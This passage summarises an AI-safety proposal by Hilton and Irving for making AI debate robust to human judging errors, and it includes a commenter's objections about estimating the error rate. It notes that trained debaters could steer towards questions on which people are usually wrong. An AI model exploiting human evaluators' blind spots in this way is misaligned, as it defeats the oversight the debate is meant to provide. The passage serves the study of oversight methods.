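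The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob can choose a rule that selects up to that fraction of questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters are unlimited in ability, Alice can win only if her argument would hold under any set of errors that small. An argument that depends on a single human answer fails because Bob can replace that answer.

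Bob's rule would be too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate, called Cliff, and asking Cliff afresh for each question whether to reject the human answer. The developers can test Cliff on a sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many answers.

A harder problem is that the fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but that doesn't tell them how often people answer those questions correctly.

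A commenter objects that nobody can measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the human ones. The reply is that a team of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers, so developers can roughly estimate ε if they also know which distribution of questions to sample. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debate stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This isn't a great option, according to the reply. It would show how much error the procedure can tolerate and still be useful, but not whether people's actual error rate is below that level.

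The commenter also doubts that many arguments would survive. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions may be relevant to any one problem, so Bob might be able to overwrite all the relevant human answers.
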